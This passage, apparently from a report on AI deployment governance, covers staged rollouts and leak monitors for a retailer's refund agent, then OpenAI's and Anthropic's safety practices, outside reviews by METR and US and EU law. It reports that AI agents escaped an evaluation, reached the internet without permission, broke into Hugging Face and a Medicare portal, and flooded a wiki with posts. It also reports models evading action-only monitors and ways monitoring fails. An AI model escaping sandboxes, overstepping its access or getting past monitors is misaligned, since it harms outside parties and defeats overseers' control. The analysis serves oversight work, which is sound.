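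Stopping at the first leak would be too strict, since even a good agent, which leaks once in 60,000 requests, has a 44% chance of leaking during the week at 10%. If the retailer waited for three leaks, it would stop the bad agent 97% of the time and the good one only 2% of the time.

The 1% stage is more useful for common faults. An agent that leaks in one of every 50 requests would do so about ten times on its first day, compared with 1,000 times at full scale. This is also the only stage at which people can read every conversation. At a minute each, 500 conversations take one person a little over eight hours, but 5,000 would take 83.

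The customers in the first stage should be a random sample, drawn at all hours of the day and night. If the retailer starts with loyal customers who volunteer, it may see few angry people and hardly any fraudsters. Even a random sample won't help much against people who adapt. A gang may not bother to study the agent until it handles every refund, so the retailer should watch refund totals closely for some time after the last stage begins.

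### A monitor that catches 80% of leaks

Suppose the retailer skipped the middle stage and the agent is now leaking customers' details ten times a day. Without a monitor, the retailer learns of the leaks only from complaints. If one in 20 people who receive someone else's details reports it, the first report arrives after two days on average. Restoring the previous version takes six more hours, by which time the agent has leaked details about 22 times.

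A monitor that catches 80% of leaks would catch eight a day, or one every three hours. The table assumes requests arrive evenly and counts from the start of a day.

| How the retailer finds out and responds | Average time until the leaks stop | Average number of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| First complaint, then a six-hour rollback | 54 hours | 22.5 |
| First leak the monitor catches, then a six-hour rollback | 9 hours | 3.8 |
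| Third leak the monitor catches, then a six-hour rollback | 15 hours | 6.3 |
| Third leak the monitor catches, then the off-switch within 15 minutes | 9.25 hours | 3.9 |

Stopping the agent at the first caught leak looks best here, but at full scale it would also stop the good agent about every day and a half. Waiting for the third caught leak of the day would reduce that to about once a month.

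The length of the rollback matters much more when the fault is worse. If a faulty update made the agent leak in every reply, a six-hour rollback would mean 12,500 leaks at full scale and 125 at 1% of traffic. Using the off-switch would limit the leaks at full scale to about 520. But switching the agent off for six hours would leave staff with 12,500 requests, more than they could answer. With a slow leak, the retailer might do better to cut the agent to 10% of traffic at once, which would reduce the leaks to one a day, and then restore the old version.

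So far the monitor only reports leaks. If it checked each reply before the customer saw it, it could block 80% of leaks, and the leak rate would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 25,000, well within the limit. But checking would slow every reply, and the retailer would be relying on the 80% catch rate, which may not last. The leaks that get through are probably of particular kinds, such as the reply about the neighbour with the red door, and if those become more common, the monitor will catch a smaller share.

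### Finding the cause and telling people

Before anyone repairs the agent, an engineer should save the recordings and note the versions of the model, its instructions and its tools. Huo and colleagues describe the task as finding out whether the agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. This can be slow because a long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), most of them irrelevant to the failure. The same request may also not produce the same fault again, so engineers may have to replay one conversation a hundred times.

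If they find that couriers have started using a new type of note that the lookup tool doesn't hide, they should search all the recordings for replies based on such notes. If the monitor caught eight leaks, it probably missed about two, and the customers affected by those need to know too.

When the agent leaks one customer's details to another, the retailer should tell the affected customer what the agent disclosed and ask the recipient to delete it, without waiting until it fully understands the cause. The law may also set a deadline for telling a regulator. Staff may not be able to tell whose address leaked, though, because the retailer masks the names in its logs. It could instead replace each name with a code that only the head of customer data can turn back into a name.

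The retailer now knows that the pass on the checklist's leak item was wrong. When the engineers reopen the item, they need to add the new notes to the test requests, because the same test would pass again. They also need to ask why nobody expected those notes. If the same person wrote the test data for the lookup item, they should reopen that item as well. If the investigation had found that someone ticked the leak item without running the test, the remedy would be different, since the test itself might be fine.

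### OpenAI's arrangements in November 2026

OpenAI described its own cycle in two documents that month. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers a model from training to general release, and OpenAI's *Control Room* explains how the company stops research work. Four kinds of protection overlap, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese news article. They are alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. OpenAI relies on different ones at each stage:

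| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

OpenAI keeps the model off the internet during research because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Isolation is less useful after release because customers need a model that can reach the outside world. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage.

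Some of the strictest controls apply to research, because research models haven't finished their safety training and researchers sometimes use far bigger set-ups than any customer would. For example, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments, so it can repair the weak points they find.

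Before staff use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. One method replays records of real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. After general release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. Because they can combine evidence from several accounts, they can find problems that a filter judging one request at a time would miss.

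Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room goes down, the output of frontier models in research stops too. This is the right default, and the retailer's rule about a broken monitor is based on it. The refund agent would handle about 20 requests in 35 seconds.

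The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the work, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Under a rule the company had announced in August, staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and otherwise they should pause the work. If the rule covered this alert, they took about five times as long as it allows.

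Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, would have helped in September only if the delay came from carrying out the stop rather than deciding on it. OpenAI now also automatically pauses any research model that reaches the internet, which addresses slow decisions. Neither measure is evidence of how fast the company could withdraw a released product. In 2025, restoring the old GPT-4o took about 24 hours.

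OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. The share varies a lot between kinds of work. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. Sending every token to the investigators would presumably take much more computing power. At the 20% rate, a retailer that pays £1,000 a day for its agent's model would pay £200 a day for monitoring, though a simple search for other customers' addresses costs far less.

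### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that four services besides Hugging Face were affected.

CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

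| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and later resumed the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems |
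| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

OpenAI's monitor worked in June. The staff on call read the alert and traced its source, but apparently no trigger required them to stop. The people in charge of the July response didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. They repaired the fault that had caused the outage and restarted the evaluations before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. The worst intrusions at Hugging Face came a few days later.

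IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes these missed signs. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Both can be true, but a company can fix its incident response much sooner than it can make its models reliably well behaved. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI might have restarted it with the same weaknesses, as it did in July.

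The response after 19 July was much stronger. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It paused research jobs that could run code or use the internet, and checked each one before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned training run on hold. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on the investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own report on the models' behaviour.

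OpenAI also extended its monitoring. It had concentrated on internal deployment and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. Any developer that chooses what to monitor by expected risk faces this problem, since it has to forecast what a model can do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

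During the pause, OpenAI used most of the freed computing power for other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved its upcoming Astra model to more secure environments on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI treats this as a sign of flexibility. Safety pauses waste less computing power when other models can use it, so managers may be more willing to order them. But the shift also makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI as a whole slowed down.

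OpenAI also decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Most of the text dated from December 2023, and by August the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had mainly used the framework to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release, but the July incident involved a research model that it never planned to release. The new version is meant to cover safeguards during training and deployment and take more account of the environments in which models work.

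The September case suggests that the response has improved. OpenAI stopped that work within hours, while more than three weeks passed between the June alert and the decision to stop the July evaluation. But this is only one case, and outsiders can't count the cases that monitors missed.

### The Medicare portal and the wiki

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

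The prime minister's anger is understandable even if the effects were minor, because a portal's operator can search its records, change its passwords and warn people only if it knows about the breach. With Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed its role the day after making the connection. A long delay can mean that a company found the breach late, or that it found it early but reported it late. Better monitoring helps with late discovery, but late reporting requires a rule about who must contact whom. Companies should therefore publish the date they discovered an incident as well as the date it happened.

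OpenAI had also not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the omission and promised rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, arguing that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that existing duties cover serious breaches and serious harm, but agrees that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts does not fit those categories well.

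Harmless incidents are worth disclosing because they can be early signs of harmful ones. Agents that leave each other messages where they shouldn't may later do so where it causes harm. Under OpenAI's November policy, the company investigates any failed safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. The Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. This is better than leaving the choice to the team whose model was involved, but the group is still part of OpenAI.

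### How monitoring fails

False alarms can make a good monitor useless. Suppose the retailer's monitor catches eight real leaks a day and wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. Staff then have 58 alerts to read each day, which takes nearly five hours at five minutes each. If the monitor wrongly flags one reply in 100, they have 508 alerts and 42 hours of reading, and fewer than one alert in 60 is real. After a week, most people would start closing alerts unread. The retailer could pay for more readers, or make the monitor less sensitive and accept that it will miss more leaks. It could also add a slower, more accurate check between the monitor and the staff, as OpenAI does.

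Each trigger needs one owner on every shift. Under OpenAI's August rule, the safety, security and research teams are all paged and all "expected to pause the activity", so each may leave it to the others. At the retailer, the lead engineer owns the leak trigger but is asleep during the night shift, so the list should also name a deputy who may act without waking anyone. An automatic stop is safer still for triggers that need no judgement, such as the lookup tool opening the wrong record.

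Logs don't reveal some harms. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a coat is too old to return, the customer may give up, and the retailer's records will show a polite conversation that ended without a complaint. Reading a small sample won't reliably find rare harms either. If ten of the day's 50,000 conversations contain leaks, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing one. The retailer could call a few dozen customers a week whose requests the agent refused, and have a person decide those cases from scratch.

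A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model later. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of its research model because it hadn't released them. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make them delete the old one or stop them from removing its safeguards. It usually can't see how they use the model either. The developer can still stage the release by offering the model only through its own servers at first and publishing the weights months later. That gives it time to find common faults, but publishing the weights is irreversible, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before taking that step.

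Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several practices for overseeing frontier systems. In December, AISI reported that recent models can better control what their written reasoning shows. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models evaded a monitor with access only to their actions more often than older ones did.

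A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best when that reasoning states what the model intends to do. OpenAI checks for this during training and before release, and its detectors also examine internal activity, which may be harder for a model to disguise. A retailer using another company's closed model can't inspect that activity, but it can still find errors such as a wrong address by checking the refund agent's replies. Not knowing a model's intentions is a much bigger problem for a developer trying to detect a model that hides what it is doing.

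### Changes that need a new assessment

Monitoring can also show that the system has changed since anyone assessed it. The retailer's list of major changes for the release review is a start, but it should also include changes in the agent's users, data and supervision:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or new instructions | Any behaviour that depended on the old version | The leak item, with new test requests |
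| A new tool or wider permissions | The agent's known routes to customer data | The lookup and leak items |
| A new group of users, such as customers who write in Polish | The test requests, and a monitor built for English | The leak item and the test of the monitor |
| A new purpose, such as advising on faulty electrical goods | The list of hazards | The whole checklist, starting with the description of use |
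| A new data source, or a merger of two databases | The assumption that each record belongs to one customer | The lookup, leak and log items |
| Ten times as many requests | The tools' speed, and the number of staff who read alerts | The drills and the staffing plan |
| Fewer staff on the night shift | The time it takes to switch the agent off | The drills |

A new purpose is probably the easiest change to miss, because nobody has to alter any software. A manager might just tell customers that the agent can now answer safety questions. Okoro and Radeljić (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that an organisation may take on a provider's responsibilities under EU law if it changes the intended purpose of someone else's system, substantially modifies it or puts its own name on it. What counts as a substantial modification is still open to interpretation, so the retailer should ask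 a lawyer before modifying the system.

Small changes can add up too. If the engineers edit the agent's instructions 20 times in a quarter, each edit may look minor, but the final version could behave quite differently from the one they tested. The 90-day expiry date on the leak evidence limits this problem. The retailer could also require a new test after every tenth edit.

Sometimes the model's developer changes the model without the deployer knowing. The retailer can ask for a fixed version and for notice before the developer withdraws it. It can also send the same 300 requests to a test copy of the agent every night and compare the replies with last month's. If the agent starts refusing twice as many refunds, someone should investigate before customers notice.

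## Outside checks on self-assessment

Suppose the next version of the refund agent leaks three times in 60,000 test requests, which fails the leak item. The operations director could raise the limit from one leak in 10,000 requests to one in 7,000, and the same result would pass. At full scale, the new limit would allow about seven leaks a day instead of five. The director may have a decent reason, but the retailer also wrote the original limit, ran the test and judged the result, and its customers would never learn that the limit had changed.

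In an external review, people outside an organisation examine its self-assessment. How much the review adds depends on what the reviewers can see and whether the organisation can stop them from sharing their findings.

### Anthropic's changes to its own rules

Frontier developers can change their own limits too. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces regular risk reports.

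The argument has some force, since a pause by one company may only change who builds the dangerous model. But competition was always the most likely reason to break the promise, so a promise that gives way to competition provides little assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility and points to costly things the company did anyway, such as delaying Mythos. Anthropic's delays in November 2026 support his defense. Without the commitment, though, outsiders have much less basis for predicting when Anthropic will pause, or for objecting when it doesn't.

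Anthropic later changed some of its thresholds as well. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the research threshold in the policy that took effect in July. A model crosses it when two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
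- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

A company can have honest reasons for rewriting a threshold, for instance if nobody could measure the old one. This version at least contains a number. But Anthropic chooses the benchmark, the earlier period to compare with, and how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. In a November filing for investors, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation of the question, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it.

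### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's self-assessments, on different terms:

| Subject of the review | What METR saw | Control over publication | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, in the February 2026 report | The report and some non-public material | METR published its original review as well as an updated one | Risk very low, but the report didn't establish this |
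| Misalignment, in the August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, and redacted nothing | Risk probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| Automated research, in the August 2026 report | The private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

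The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 15 randomly sampled staff all answered "no", up to 18% of all staff could still disagree. METR also criticised the survey's wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

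METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It also objected that the report ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That objection has proved relevant, because by November the argument was about exactly this kind of speed-up.

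METR asked readers to rely on its original review, although it expected Anthropic to correct the report. This is a good rule for any reviewer, because if only the review of the corrected version remains available, the self-assessment appears to have been sound from the start. METR (2026) had likewise published reviews of two versions of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

The October review of the misalignment section was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they gave most of the credit to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't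 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that can't do much harm is safe even if its developer's argument is poor. But each new model is more capable than the last, so this reason for agreeing with Anthropic gets weaker with every release.

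For the third review, METR's staff could examine evidence beyond the report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

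METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Both ranges include the threshold of two, so the data don't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore says only that the models available on 15 July had plausibly done so.

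Anthropic's public report sounded more certain than the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did, and only someone who had seen both could point this out.

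### What reviewers see, and who can silence them

A document review is the quickest form of outside check, but a reviewer who reads only the company's argument can find little beyond gaps in its logic. If the retailer sent its completed checklist to a consultant, the consultant might notice that two night drills list the same time, but couldn't discover that couriers' notes exist.

Even a favourable review is weaker evidence if the company could have vetoed its publication. Suppose ten companies commission reviews, four of the reviews are bad, and two of those four companies block publication. Readers see six good reviews and two bad ones, and conclude that a quarter of the companies have a problem when the true share is 40%. Anthropic didn't use its veto in October, but readers never see the reviews that companies do block. A right to withdraw information has a similar effect. In METR's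 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could withdraw or redact information but had no right to approve the final text.

The argument for embedded assessors, who work inside the company, is that many dangers don't show up in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on things no test of the model can measure, such as whether the company monitors all its internal uses of the model.

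Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators. SecureBio and Accenture get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so Johnson overstated their position in describing all three as having "employee-like access".

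OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

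In September, Altman had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The restrictions matter because assessors with an agreed scope mostly find problems where the company lets them look. At the retailer, a tester whose contract covered only the lookup tool would miss the couriers' notes. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can at least learn what it did not examine.

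Governments test models too. The UK's AISI sees how a model behaves, sometimes before release and with safeguards switched off, but it doesn't normally see the company's monitoring or its meetings. Its great advantage is that it doesn't need the developer as a customer, so it can publish embarrassing findings. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Those actions affected real people, so outside testers need a checklist as much as developers do. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and one that disliked its reports could withdraw that access.

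| Form of review | What the reviewer can see | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The company's argument, perhaps unredacted | The company, if it has a veto |
| Embedded at Anthropic (METR) | Internal tools, data and staff | Anthropic can redact, with no veto |
| Embedded at OpenAI | The areas agreed in advance | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Government testing | The model's behaviour | Mainly the government, though the developer can refuse access |
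| Independent audit | Records and practice, compared with a standard | It depends on the contract, or on the law that requires the audit |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, isn't independent enough, and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses connections that would probably require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

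Gyges is right that METR has little power. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has only the access a company chooses to give it. The point about independence is weaker than it looks, since METR has publicly told Anthropic that its report was badly argued and that the company may have crossed its own threshold. The shortage of unconnected experts would also remain without METR. For example, some of the people who wrote or advised on a recent Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

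A scheduled review can also help before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how preparing transcripts for METR led staff to discover the fourth break-in.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an external review of a risk report even if executives haven't invited a reviewer. It had not requested one for the August report when Mowshowitz discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

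### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

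The law mostly lets the developer decide what goes in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as trusting companies to choose their own practices while giving government the means to check their claims. AI changes quickly and legislators have little evidence, so if they chose the practices themselves, they might lock in bad rules for years. But the law doesn't require an outside review. A developer only has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and it can legally report that it used none.

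The design also gives companies a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal deployment. Amodei defends this too as flexibility. Any company's lawyers would advise this, because a regulator can punish the company for breaking the rules in its legal framework but not for leaving a rule out.

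The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required for models it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI may well have meant that, but a company has an advantage if it can explain afterwards what its own rule meant, so a framework should define its terms carefully.

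New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Until then, a developer can comply with all three states' laws without anyone outside the company checking its work.

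Congress could change this. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. But federal law could also weaken the states' rules. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of them.

### Deadlines and people who report

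California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's definition includes deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal may have fallen outside this definition because its direct effects were minor. The agents' takeover of an abandoned wiki may also have fallen outside it.

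Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents to the EU. The deadlines in the EU's code of practice range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on the company's response. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. This gap is a problem now that evaluators work inside developers' offices. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.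 The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

None of the American frontier laws applies to the retailer because it doesn't train models, but data-protection law does. Under the British and EU rules, the retailer has 72 hours after learning of a leak to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It must also tell the affected customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. If the head of customer data is away for a long weekend, the 72 hours can run out before anybody reads the alert.

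### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI used in areas such as hiring, education and credit as "high-risk". Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the developer, must show that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of these uses, the provider makes this conformity assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and many AI systems in products that already needed outside assessment, such as medical devices. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

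Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a similar agent would be if the retailer used it to rank job applicants.

The provider can also conclude that a system in one of these areas isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasoning, and systems that profile people can't be exempted. Still, the provider decides both whether the strict rules apply and whether it has met them. New York City has already tried letting companies judge whether a rule applies to them.

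### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates beforehand. On paper, the law is stricter than most AI laws because it requires an outside audit.

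But the law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define that condition narrowly. An employer whose recruiters also read the applications can conclude that the software is just one factor among many and needs no audit.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used the kind of hiring software the law covers, and others may have decided that theirs was out of scope. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that complies from one that ignores the law.

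Employers also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover them. A published audit showing that a tool selects fewer women or Black applicants could help a rejected candidate sue, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500.

Enforcement did little to fix this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints, and it received two in two years. Candidates who don't know that software ranked them don't know to complain. Staff at the city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools.

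Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid the laws that cover them altogether, because revenue and computing power are much easier to check than whether software "substantially assists" a recruiter. But those laws have the same weakness wherever a developer decides for itself whether an incident is "critical" or a model has reached a threshold. A simple remedy is to make companies file their reasons for deciding that a rule doesn't apply. In New York, an employer would then have had to state that it used no such tool, or explain why its tool was exempt, and the city could have checked a random sample of those statements.

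### Secrets, delays and another round of box-ticking

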